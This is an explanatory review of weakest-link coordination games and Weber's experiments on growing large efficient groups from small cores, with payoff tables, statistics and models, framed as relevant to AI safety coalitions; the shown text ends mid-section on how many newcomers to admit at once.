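# Growing large cooperative groups from small cores: weakest-link experiments and AI safety coalitions

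## Why do large groups fail in weakest-link games?

In a weakest-link game, each player pays for their own effort and benefits from the lowest effort in the group. Economists, who also call it the minimum-effort game, use it to study teams that do only as well as their worst member. In the laboratory, pairs of players usually settle on the highest effort. Groups of eight or more usually end up at the lowest, even though everyone would earn more if they all chose the highest. Experimenters have found some ways to get large groups to choose high effort, such as starting with a small core and adding newcomers slowly, or letting members exclude one another. These methods may also help coalitions of AI developers and governments that commit to safety measures, where one careless member might undo the caution of the rest. How well they would work there depends partly on why large groups fail.

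The standard illustration is Anarchia, a fictional island from a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) retell the example in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*. The island is circular, and each citizen owns a slice running from the centre to the sea. Anarchia has no government, so each citizen decides alone how high a dike to build along their own coast. The land is flat, so if the sea comes over one dike, it floods the whole island. Protection therefore depends on the lowest dike, and building higher than that adds no protection.

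Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, expressed the idea as a formula in which the amount of the public good available to everyone equals the smallest individual contribution. On Anarchia, a person who builds nothing therefore gets flooded along with everyone else. With an ordinary public good, such as a lighthouse fund, the total counts instead, so someone who gives nothing still enjoys what the others paid for.

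*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) gives real-world examples of weakest-link situations. A plane can't leave until the slowest ground crew has finished, and hackers can enter a computer network through a weakly protected node and work inwards from there.

### The payoffs

In the usual experiment, players choose whole numbers from 1 to 7 in place of dike heights. They choose at the same time and without talking, which makes this a problem of tacit coordination: each must match the others without any agreement beforehand. A player then earns

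payoff = benefit × group minimum − cost × own effort + constant

where the group minimum is the lowest number anyone chose and the benefit per unit is larger than the cost per unit. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a benefit of $0.20, a cost of $0.10 and a constant of $0.20, which gives these earnings per round:

| Own choice | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | Min. 7 |
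| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.30 | | | | | | |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 | | | | | |
| 3 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | | | | |
| 4 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 | | | |
| 5 | −$0.10 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | | |
| 6 | −$0.20 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | |
| 7 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 |

Each player earns $0.90 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.30 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses $0.30, while the player who chose 1 still earns $0.30.

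Suppose everyone chooses 4 and earns $0.60. A player who moves up to 5 pays another $0.10, but the minimum stays at 4, so she ends up with $0.50. If she moves down to 3, she saves $0.10 in effort but loses $0.20 because the minimum falls to 3, so she again ends up with $0.50. An outcome like this, where nobody gains by moving alone, is called a Nash equilibrium. The same arithmetic holds at every level, so the game has seven of them. Players earn $0.10 more each at every equilibrium than at the one below it. The efficient equilibrium is the one where everyone chooses 7, and the lowest equilibrium is the one where everyone chooses 1.

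This problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. In Weber's game, no player gains by choosing a lower number when everyone else chooses 7. In a two-player version, a player who chooses 1 when the other chooses 7 gets $0.30, but would get $0.90 by also choosing 7. For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, choosing 1 would have to pay more than $0.90 in that case.

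The weakest-link game is a kind of assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the others will. The standard example is the stag hunt, which Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces to Rousseau's writing of 1755. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while any of them can catch rabbits alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while another chases rabbits gets nothing.

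Groups can fail, then, because players lack confidence in one another. Even players who know the rules and payoffs perfectly may doubt what the others will do, which economists call strategic uncertainty. An encyclopedia article, *Coordination Failure*, attributes such failures entirely to this uncertainty, with no conflict of interest required. A group that lacks confidence may need only reassurance, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma would still want to defect however much they were reassured.

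### How doubt grows with the size of the group

A simple calculation shows why reassurance is harder to come by in a large group. Suppose there are n players, and each of the others chooses 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise, independently. The chance that all n − 1 of them choose 7 is p^(n−1). A player who chooses 7 earns $0.90 if they all do and loses $0.30 if even one does not. Choosing 1 earns a safe $0.30. So 7 is the better bet only if

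0.90 × p^(n−1) − 0.30 × (1 − p^(n−1)) ≥ 0.30

which simplifies to p^(n−1) ≥ 0.5. The player has to think it at least as likely as not that every single one of the others will choose 7. The 0.5 is the cost of effort divided by its benefit, $0.10 over $0.20, and it is the same for a group of any size. The confidence she needs in each individual is what changes. The table gives that figure, and then shows what happens to a player who trusts each of the others at 90 percent.

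| Players | Confidence needed in each other player | Chance that all others choose 7, if each does so with probability 0.9 | Expected earnings from choosing 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | $0.78 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | $0.67 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.48 | $0.27 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.31 | $0.08 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.09 | −$0.19 |

If a player has 90 percent trust in each other player, which would count as high in most settings, 7 is an excellent choice in a pair. At the same level of trust, choosing 7 earns slightly less on average than the safe $0.30 in a group of eight, and it loses money on average in a group of 24.

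Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that to choose 7, a player must expect the others to find it obviously right and to believe that everyone else does too. Someone who wants to choose 7 may hold back because she suspects that others are holding back for the same reason. If enough players think this way, their suspicion turns out to be correct.

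The calculation makes two questionable assumptions. One is that the others choose either 7 or 1, when they can choose any whole number between. Relaxing this assumption does not help large groups much. Moving up one level raises a player's expected payoff only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose the higher level or above. If each of the others is equally likely to pick any of the seven numbers, the best choice is 4 in a pair, 3 in a group of three, and 1 in groups of six or more.

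The result depends more on the assumption of independence. If the others all tended to do the same thing, for example because they had seen the same encouraging evidence, the confidence needed would stay near 0.5 whatever the size of the group. A large group therefore struggles when its members have to guess about each person separately, but a shared reason to expect high effort could in principle help it succeed.

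### The original experiments

The best-known experiments on the game are in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16. The payoffs were Weber's with $0.40 added to every cell, so that nobody could lose money. After each round the experimenters announced only the group minimum, though Crawford reports that announcing everyone's choices seems to have made little difference. A player could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 over a typical two-hour session, enough to matter to students at the time.

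In the first round, 31 percent of players in the large groups chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. Yet after the third round the minimum was 1 in all seven sessions, and by the tenth round 72 percent of players were choosing 1.

The players seem to have understood their incentives, since they abandoned high effort only when it was risky. After the ten rounds, most of the groups played a version in which effort cost nothing. A player then had no reason to choose anything below 7, because a high number could help and could never hurt. In this version, 84 percent chose 7 in the first round, and 96 percent did by the fifth. When the experimenters brought back the cost of effort, this near-unanimity did not last, and within five rounds 84 percent of the players were choosing 1.

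Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs as the large groups. When the pairs stayed together from round to round, 90 percent of the players reached 7 within seven rounds. These players had already seen a large group fall to low choices, in most cases twice, so pessimism or unusual caution among the students is unlikely to explain the earlier failures.

Playing in pairs was not enough, because choices drifted with no clear trend when players got a new partner every round. A player with a fixed partner can stay at 7 for a few rounds, accepting a small loss, to give that partner a reason to choose a higher number. Both gain as soon as the partner does. Crawford suspects that players in fixed pairs were trying to influence each other this way, whereas elsewhere they mostly used past rounds to predict what would happen next.

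Weber collected the results of this and several later studies that used seven effort levels. The table shows the distribution of group minima in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
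| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The steepest fall comes between two players and three, and most people wouldn't call three a large group. The bottom half of the table is based on only 14 groups, and later results are a little less stark. Riedl and colleagues ran groups of eight and of 24 for 30 rounds each. A few of the groups of eight coordinated efficiently, but none of the groups of 24 did. They also cite a study in which Danish participants did better than usual in groups of up to six and had mixed results in groups of nine. Pairs can fail too if effort costs enough relative to its benefit, as the calculation above suggests. If the cost rises from $0.10 to $0.15, a player needs 75 percent confidence in their partner. The safest reading is that failure becomes much more likely as groups grow and is close to certain somewhere above eight or nine players, at least among strangers who cannot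 talk.

### Why failed groups stay down

Large groups and pairs made similar choices in the first round and differed mainly afterwards, in how players responded to what they saw. In the large groups, 31 percent of players opened with 7, compared with 37 percent in the changing pairs, though the players in pairs had already been through the earlier failures. Crawford describes opening choices as roughly similar across all versions of the game. This does not fit very well with the explanation that players in large groups calculate that 7 is a bad bet and therefore choose 1.

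In a group of twelve, the players' first choices might be scattered between 3 and 7. When the experimenter announces a minimum of 3, everyone who chose higher learns that they wasted money, and most of them lower their choices. If one of them goes too far and chooses 2, the next minimum is 2. In a large group someone nearly always goes too far, so the group follows its most pessimistic member down. This happens much less often with two players. In Crawford's account, players adjust towards what they last observed, with some random variation, and under a minimum rule that variation pushes a large group steadily downwards. Another explanation of the size effect comes from noisy-choice models, in which players make mistakes at random.

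A companion experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that the minimum rule causes the collapse. Groups of nine played a game in which the benefit depended on the median effort, and players paid a penalty for being far from it. The groups settled at their first-round median, which was usually below the best outcome, but they did not slide to the bottom. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty worked differently from the cost of effort in the weakest-link game. Still, weakest-link groups of nine normally collapse, whereas one pessimistic player could not pull down the rest in this game.

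Weber notes that the groups in these studies could not raise their minimum again after it had fallen to 1. The payoff table shows why. In a group of twelve at the lowest equilibrium, each player earns $0.30 a round. A player who chooses 7 to lead the others up earns −$0.30 instead, and the announced minimum is still 1, so the others do not learn that she tried. Ten rounds of this would cost her $6 compared with choosing 1, and the minimum would not rise unless all eleven others also chose higher numbers. In a pair, only one other player would have to follow.

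Riedl and colleagues report that lowering the cost of effort or raising the rewards has improved results in groups of four, though not to full efficiency. Letting players talk or giving them a leader works in very small groups but is less reliable in larger ones.

Yet firms and communities far larger than any laboratory group face problems of this kind every day, and many of them cope. Both Weber and Riedl and colleagues start from this puzzle. Some of the gap must come from what the experiments leave out, since a firm can give orders and dismiss people, and firms that never learned to coordinate may not have survived to be observed. Weber also noticed that the laboratory groups had all begun at full size, while most real organisations begin with a handful of founders, when coordination is still easy. Weber's experiments tested whether a group that starts small can keep its high effort as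 it grows.

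## Can a large efficient group be grown from a pair?

Sometimes it can. Weber started nine groups with two players each and added newcomers who had seen all of the group's past minima. Three of the groups reached twelve members with everyone still choosing 7, but in another three the minimum had fallen to 1 by that size. The same happened in all three groups whose newcomers knew nothing of the past. In the groups that began with twelve members, the minimum never rose above 4 and always ended at 1.

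The idea goes back to Weber's doctoral thesis, *Interdependence in organizations and laboratory groups* (2000), which supported it with theory, experiments and a field example.

### How the sessions ran

Weber ran 17 sessions with twelve students each, 204 in all, at Stanford, Caltech, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Santa Cruz. The students played for the payoffs in the table above. The instructions described each choice as the time a person spends on their section of a joint report. This framing had made no difference in an earlier study. The experimenter read the instructions aloud and checked that everyone understood. In each round, the players handed in their numbers on slips of paper. The experimenter wrote the minimum on the board, had the players work out their earnings, and wiped the board before the next round.

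Five sessions were controls, in which all twelve students played together for 12 rounds and heard nothing about growth. In the other twelve sessions, participants 1 and 2 played alone at first and the rest joined on a fixed schedule, which Weber calls a growth path. Everyone received a copy of the schedule at the start, so they all knew when each newcomer would join.

There were three similar growth paths, each 22 rounds long. The pair played alone for five or six rounds. A third player then joined, and the group stayed at three for two to four rounds. After that it grew faster, and from the seventh member onwards a new player joined every round. The group reached twelve in round 18 or 19. Players joined one at a time, except that one path added the last two together.

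The waiting students earned a fixed sum for each round they sat out. Weber did not tell them the amount, because the players might have used it to coordinate. To show that the amount did not depend on the results, the experimenter put it in an envelope at the front of the room and opened the envelope at the end.

In nine of the growth sessions, which Weber calls the history condition, the waiting students sat in the same room and saw every minimum, and the players knew this. In the other three, the no-history condition, the waiting students sat in another room and learned none of the minima before joining.

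### What happened as the groups grew

The pairs did about as well as pairs usually do. In eleven of the twelve growth sessions, the minimum was 7 for at least two consecutive rounds before anyone joined, and the remaining pair settled at 6. The table shows each group's results from that point, with the average minimum at each group size in the middle columns.

| Session | Campus | 2 players | 3 players | 4–6 players | 7–11 players | First round with 12 | All rounds with 12 |
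| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **History** | | | | | | | |
| 1 | Stanford | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Stanford | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | Stanford | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Stanford | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | Santa Cruz | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | Santa Cruz | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | Santa Cruz | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
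| 8 | Carnegie Mellon | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 9 | Carnegie Mellon | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| **No history** | | | | | | | |
| 10 | Carnegie Mellon | 5.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 11 | Carnegie Mellon | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 12 | Carnegie Mellon | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Sessions 4, 8 and 9 kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to twelve members. This required all thirty newcomers to choose 7 the first time they played. In the original experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, only about a third of first-time players chose 7.

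In some of the other groups, the minimum fell and then held steady. Session 2's minimum fell to 5 early on and stayed there as seven or eight more people joined. Session 3's fell to 5 when the third player joined, stayed there until the group had nine members, and then dropped straight to 1. Even the three history groups that failed kept their minimum above 1 until they had at least nine members. This was an improvement on earlier studies, in which groups of that size had collapsed quickly.

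The groups with uninformed entrants broke down much sooner. All three had dropped below 7 by the time they had four members and were at 1 by the time they had eight. In each session at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 in their first round, so one unusually cautious person can't explain the breakdown. That is roughly what one would expect from people who were new to the game and didn't know that the founding pair had succeeded.

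High effort was also fragile at the end. In sessions 2, 4, 5 and 8 the minimum dropped in one of the last two rounds, and in three of those sessions the averages imply that it fell to 1. Only session 9 kept a minimum of 7 to the end. Weber notes that last-round drops are common in these games. A few players may try to come out ahead of the others, or expect someone else to. A group with no known end date would not face this particular problem, but the drops show that high effort could still break down easily after 17 or more successful rounds.

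### How strong is the evidence?

Weber compared the three conditions in the fourth round that each group played with twelve members, the latest round available for every session.

| Choice | Control (60 players) | History (108 players) | No history (36 players) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 or 6 | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 1 | 22% | 31% | 97% |

With history, 30 percent of players chose 7, compared with 5 percent in the control sessions and none without history. The share choosing 1 was also higher with history than in the controls. Weber points out that the failed groups had usually been failing for several rounds before they reached twelve players, so their members had had more time to settle on 1, while choices in the control groups were still falling. By the payoff formula, the average player in this round earned about $0.48 with history, $0.20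 in the controls and $0.30 without history.

If each choice counts as independent evidence, these differences are hard to explain by chance. A test of the full distribution of choices gives p-values of about 0.001 or less when comparing history with each of the other conditions. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the treatment made no difference.) The gap in average choice was smaller, at 3.89 with history and 3.18 in the controls (p = 0.02).

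But the choices are not independent, because people in the same session see and react to the same minima. Of the 32 players who chose 7 with history, 24 were in the two sessions that still had a minimum of 7. Counting them as 24 independent successes greatly exaggerates what the experiment found, as Weber notes.

The safer approach is to count each session once and compare only the minima. In the fourth round with twelve members, these were:

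- Control: 1, 1, 1, 1, 4
- History: 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7
- No history: 1, 1, 1

In the session-level test, the p-value is just under 0.10 for history against control and 0.07 for history against no history. Neither meets the usual 0.05 standard, and both come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them. Weber calls the session-level test extremely conservative, which is fair, but with only five control sessions and three no-history sessions, it had little chance of producing a strong result.

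The choice of round probably made the history condition look slightly worse against the control. Session 4 had only four rounds with twelve members, so its fourth was the last of the session. Its minimum was 7 when it reached twelve members, but it enters the comparison at 4 because of a late drop. The control session with a minimum of 4 counts as a partial success, although its minimum later fell to 1.

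Earlier experiments strengthen the case. Weber's summary of them includes 14 groups of eight or more, all at 1 by the fifth round. If these count as extra controls, one of the 19 groups that started large was above 1, compared with five of the nine that grew with history. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.007. The comparison is rough, because the groups differed in size and played in different laboratories, and a few of Riedl and colleagues' groups of eight reached efficiency unaided. Still, it seems very likely that the grown groups did better than they would have if they had started at twelve.

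The evidence for the finding about history is weaker, because the no-history sessions differed from the others in more than what the newcomers knew. Weber had already run the other sessions when two referees suggested adding this condition. In the history sessions, everyone handed in a slip each round, even those not playing, so no one could tell who was in the group. In the no-history sessions, each newcomer walked in from another room, which revealed their participant number. The players already in the group sat facing away from the door to avoid eye contact. Coded or private messages could have preserved anonymity, but then the players would no longer all have known that everyone had the same information.

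These differences seem unlikely to account for such a large gap. The three no-history sessions and history sessions 8 and 9 all took place at Carnegie Mellon and followed the same growth path. Sessions 8 and 9 were at 7 when they reached twelve members, while the no-history sessions were at 1. Five sessions are very few, but neither the campus nor the growth path can explain the contrast between them.

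A bigger gap in the design is that every growth path was slow. No group of ten watched a pair succeed and then joined it all at once. The experiment supports growth with informed entrants over starting large, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the slow pace and how much from watching others succeed.

### Learning to expect a drop

Most falls in the minimum came when someone joined. Weber counted 34 falls across the twelve growth sessions, and 24 of them came in a round when the group grew. Six came after the group had reached twelve members, three before it had started growing, and one during a pause in growth.

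In the growth paths from all the sessions, the minimum fell in 21 percent of the 112 rounds in which someone joined, but in 2 percent of the 44 rounds in which a group partway through its growth took in nobody. Many of these pauses came when the group had only three members, so the 2 percent figure somewhat understates the risk for larger groups. Still, if the minimum did not fall when someone joined, it usually held until the next person joined.

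In session 1, the minimum fell by 1 a few times as people joined, and the players came to expect the same drop whenever the group grew. In later rounds, several members lowered their choices in advance. This was sensible for each of them, because if the minimum is 5, a newcomer is due, and you expect someone to choose 4, you earn $0.60 by choosing 4 and only $0.50 by staying at 5. But when enough players reason this way, their expectation causes the drop. The minimum had reached 1 by the time the group had twelve members.

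Weber describes this as a precedent about change. Players usually expect the last minimum to repeat, but here they had learned what happens to the minimum when the group grows. A newcomer who has watched the group's whole history will learn the same thing. Knowing the history therefore helps only if the record is encouraging. If the minimum fell at each of the last three admissions, the next entrant has good reason to choose low.

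A similar rule appeared in a later session, in which the group did not follow a fixed schedule. The minimum fell every time the group grew and rose by exactly 1 in every other round. By the later rounds, all twelve players were following this rule precisely. Large groups in the earlier experiments almost never raised their minimum, but here a shared expectation of recovery was apparently enough to get twelve people to move up together. The group in Session 1 had little chance to develop such a rule, because it grew almost without pause once it had more than three members.

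### When a manager sets the pace

That later session was part of a follow-up experiment, which Weber described in an unpublished 2005 paper and summarised in the 2006 article. In each of the experiment's four sessions, one participant acted as a manager and decided when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, so the minimum fell.

Two of the managers then started over and grew their groups more slowly. Both reached twelve members, one with a minimum of 6 and the other with a minimum of 7. The success rate of two out of four was no better than with fixed schedules, but these two groups succeeded after a failure, which groups on fixed schedules had no chance to do.

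Weber concludes from this that the pace of growth may matter, and that the people in charge may not see at first that they need to go slowly. He also suggests that a manager who adds people only when certain conditions are met could do better than one who follows a rigid schedule. On the fixed paths, the next person joined on schedule whether or not the group had recovered from the last addition. A manager could instead wait for, say, three rounds at 7 before letting in anyone else.

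Four sessions are too few to establish much of this. The slower attempts were also second attempts, made after the players had gained experience with the game and seen what went wrong, so the slower pace may explain only part of the improvement. Weber says that the 2006 results offer no remedy for a group that is already large and stuck at a low minimum. A restart might be one, but only if the group has a manager with the power to shrink it to a few people and build it up again.

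### Later tests of growth

No direct replication or reanalysis of the experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, although the data have been public since Weber's article came out and the bibliographic database EconPapers listed 169 citations of it in March 2025. A large project that repeated 18 economics experiments, 11 of them successfully, covered only papers from 2011 to 2014, so it did not include Weber's.

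According to *Best practices in replication*, one of that project's seven failures was another minimum-effort experiment, which tested whether a sense of shared identity helps players coordinate. Unlike the original participants, those in the repeat did not hear the instructions read aloud, so they may have been less sure that everyone else had understood the same thing. If details like this can change the outcome, a result based on 17 sessions from one research programme needs repeating.

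Several later experiments build on the idea but change a basic part of the design. *One Step at a Time* (2020) keeps the group the same size and raises the stakes gradually. In *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*, the entrants come from a group that has coordinated badly, and some treatments limit or screen their entry. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* lets players leave groups and merge them as they choose.

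*Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) is the closest test of how the pace of growth affects cooperation. It used a public-good game, in which cooperation is harder to sustain than in a weakest-link game. Each player received 20 units per round and could keep them or put them into a common account, which the experimenters multiplied and shared out equally. A player always earned more in a given round by keeping everything, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The multiplier rose with group size, so a large group could earn more per person than a small one if its members kept contributing.

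The experiment began with groups of six. After one round, the two highest contributors split off as a pair, and the other four played separately. Ten rounds of this produced the intended contrast, with average contributions of 15.9 units in the pairs and 5.4 in the fours. The four then joined the pair, either all at once in round 15 or one at a time in rounds 15, 17, 19 and 21. Each condition had 14 groups of six.

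Slow growth worked better than fast growth. In the first six rounds after both kinds of group were complete, members contributed an average of 9.7 units after slow growth, about 70 percent more than the 5.7 units after fast growth. The p-value for this difference is 0.07 when each group is treated as one observation. Contributions declined in both kinds of group, and in the last ten rounds they averaged 6.7 units after slow growth and 3.4 after fast growth.

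Much of the gap between the original pairs appeared before anyone joined them. The players learned the schedule three rounds before the first newcomer joined. During those three rounds, pairs expecting slow growth contributed 15.5 units on average, and pairs expecting all four newcomers at once contributed 10.0. The slow-growth pairs had already been slightly ahead in the preceding five rounds, at 16.1 against 13.9, so the announcement does not explain the whole difference. But as in Weber's session 1, people seem to have lowered their effort because of the growth they expected.

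In a third condition, Ranehill and colleagues let the members of the growing group vote each round on how many people to admit. These groups made the opposite mistake from Weber's managers and admitted too few people. Only three of the 14 ever reached six members, and the most common final size was three. The newest members were the most reluctant to admit others, voting for further entry 16 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the founding pair.

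The voters had some reason for caution, since the groups that stopped at three contributed 15.4 units on average and those that grew to six only 2.8. The pairs that went on to admit everyone had already been contributing much less, so part of this gap existed before they grew. But caution also meant forgoing earnings. Where the experimenters imposed slow growth, the founding pair's average earnings rose from 25.2 units per round before growth to 28.1 in the first six rounds after it ended. The groups that voted earned, on average, about as little as those that had grown all at once.

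## Why does slow growth work, and when should it fail?

Weber argues that doubt does the most damage in a large group, so a group should stay small while its members are unsure of one another and become large only when most of the doubt has gone. His formal model of this adapts one from Crawford's *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* (1995). Weber's unpublished 2005 paper contains the proofs, and his 2006 article summarises them.

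### How players choose in the model

Each player starts with a first impression of what to choose. These impressions scatter at random around a common average, and the amount of scatter represents strategic uncertainty. After the first round, an incumbent follows this rule:

next choice = (1 − w) × own last choice + w × last group minimum + noise

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the group's record influences the player's next choice. If w is 0.5, someone who chose 7 when the minimum was 5 now leans towards 6. The noise is random, averages zero, and shrinks from round to round as players learn to predict one another. After adding the noise, the player rounds the result to a whole number.

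An informed entrant has no last choice, so a first impression takes its place:

entrant's choice = (1 − w) × first impression + w × last group minimum + noise

An entrant who has not seen the group's record has only a first impression to go on. Their arrival also makes everyone more uncertain, because the incumbents know that the entrant has not seen it.

Without noise, the minimum could never fall after the first round, because the rule moves players only part of the way towards the previous minimum. Yet in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it still had room to fall. Crawford explains this by differences in how players reacted to the same announcement, which let some overshoot the previous minimum.

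This risk grows with the size of the group. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the lower of two players' choices will average 0.56 below the expected choice, and the lowest of twelve will average 1.63 below it. If the players have learned what to expect and the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.25, the lowest of twelve will average only 0.41 below, so by this measure they are safer than two inexperienced players.

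Crawford's estimates for the original large groups show how much this pull can add up to. The average first impression was 5.45, the weight on the last minimum was 0.25, and the spread in players' choices, added up over all rounds, was very probably at least 10. For 15 players, the lowest is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean. The model therefore predicts that choices will end up, on average, no higher than about

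5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.10

which is close to what happened.

### The two results

Weber's main result compares a group that starts at full size with one that starts smaller and grows to that size by adding only informed entrants. In every round, and for every effort level m,

P(minimum of the grown group ≥ m) ≥ P(minimum of the full-size group ≥ m)

Statisticians call the grown group's minimum "stochastically higher". The same holds for individual choices.

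A further result compares two groups that both grow by adding informed entrants. If one grows more slowly, meaning it starts smaller, is never larger than the other, and never adds more people in a round, its choices and minima are also stochastically higher.

The smaller group has an advantage in the first round because it has fewer people who might choose a low number. Three conditions preserve that advantage:

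- The pull towards the last minimum never drags players down faster in the grown group.
- The noise is never larger in the grown group, provided that all its entrants are informed.
- The grown group never has more members, so it never has more chances of an unusually low choice.

Uninformed entrants violate the condition on noise. A group that admits them can lose its early lead, and the model no longer guarantees that growing helps. Weber's no-history sessions are consistent with this, but they don't show that the incumbents became less certain, because the newcomers' own low choices would have lowered the minimum anyway.

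The condition also relies on the assumption that watching a game teaches people as much as playing it, since an informed entrant's noise in the model is as small as an incumbent's. That may be roughly true of Weber's students, who saw every minimum, but it is less likely to be true of someone who has only read a summary.

The inequality does not establish how large the benefit is. If a full-size group had a 5 percent chance of keeping its minimum at 5 or above, the inequality would hold whether the grown group's chance was 50 percent or 6 percent. Some grown groups should still collapse, as three of Weber's nine did.

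The results also don't guarantee that a group will settle above the lowest equilibrium. Crawford proves that if the noise dies away fast enough, the players' choices will converge on one of the game's equilibria, but chance events determine which one. If a small amount of noise persists forever, the long-run prediction is the lowest equilibrium, because a group falls much more easily than it recovers. Crawford mentions players continually entering and leaving as one source of permanent noise. Weber's groups stopped growing at twelve, so they don't show how a group would fare if its membership kept changing.

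Some evidence suggests that growth helps in other games too. In *Growing Cooperation*, Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2025) formed large groups by merging smaller ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These groups cooperated significantly more than groups of the same size that had started large. Their members were also more likely to use lenient strategies, which don't retaliate at the first defection. The result on pace is consistent with the public-good experiment by Ranehill and colleagues.

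### An entrant who leans towards 5

Suppose a newcomer whose first impression is 5 joins a group that has been at 7. Leaving out the noise, her choice depends on the weight she gives to the record:

- With a weight of 0.2, she leans towards 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 and chooses 5.
- With a weight of 0.8, she leans towards 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 and chooses 7.

In the low-weight case, the minimum drops to 5. Each incumbent earns $0.50 that round instead of $0.90, and the newcomer earns $0.70. If the incumbents also have a weight of 0.2, they lean towards 6.6, 6.3 and then 6.0 over the next three rounds, and reach 5 seven rounds after she joined. This calculation carries the unrounded figures forward. If the players rounded at every step, the incumbents would stay at 7 and keep wasting effort. Nothing in the rule brings the minimum back up, so the next newcomer sees a record that ends in 5.

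In the high-weight case, everyone stays at 7, and the next newcomer sees a longer run of success.

A high weight on the record can also do harm, because it raises newcomers' choices but makes incumbents quick to follow a drop. If the newcomer's first impression is 4, a weight of 0.8 gives 6.4, so she chooses 6. The incumbents then lean towards 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.2, and the whole group is at 6 one round later.

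To choose 7 on joining a group at 7, an entrant must give the group's record a weight of at least 0.50 if her first impression is 6, 0.75 if it is 5, and 0.92 if it is 1. These weights are well above Crawford's estimate of 0.25. At 0.25, a typical newcomer with the average first impression of 5.45 would lean towards 5.8 and choose 6. Thirty newcomers in a row would then be very unlikely to choose 7, yet this happened in Weber's three most successful sessions. Those newcomers probably gave the record much more weight than Crawford's players did, perhaps because they had watched an unbroken run of 7s, while Crawford's players were in failing groups.

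The model also assumes that players ignore their own influence on the minimum, which is reasonable in a group of 15 but not in a pair. With Crawford's large-group estimates, it would predict that pairs end up at about 4, whereas most real pairs reach 7. Because it assumes that players look only at the last minimum, it cannot explain why members in Weber's session 1 lowered their choices in advance. The model therefore probably underestimates how well founding pairs coordinate and overestimates how well groups coordinate once they have learned to expect trouble.

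### How many newcomers at once?

The earlier calculation also applies to incumbents, for whom 7 is the better bet only if there is at least a 0.5 chance that everyone else chooses it. Suppose a group will have twelve members after the next admission, and an incumbent thinks each of the other incumbents has a 99 percent chance of choosing 7 and each newcomer an 80 percent chance. With one newcomer and ten other incumbents, the chance that all eleven choose 7 is 0.99^10 × 0.8, or about 0.72. The table compares this with larger intakes. As before, it assumes that people choose independently and pick either 7 or 1.

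| Newcomers at once | Other incumbents | Chance that all eleven choose 7 | Expected earnings from choosing 7 | Trust needed in each newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.72 | $0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.58 | $0.40 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.47 | $0.27 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.25 | $0.00 | 0.90 |

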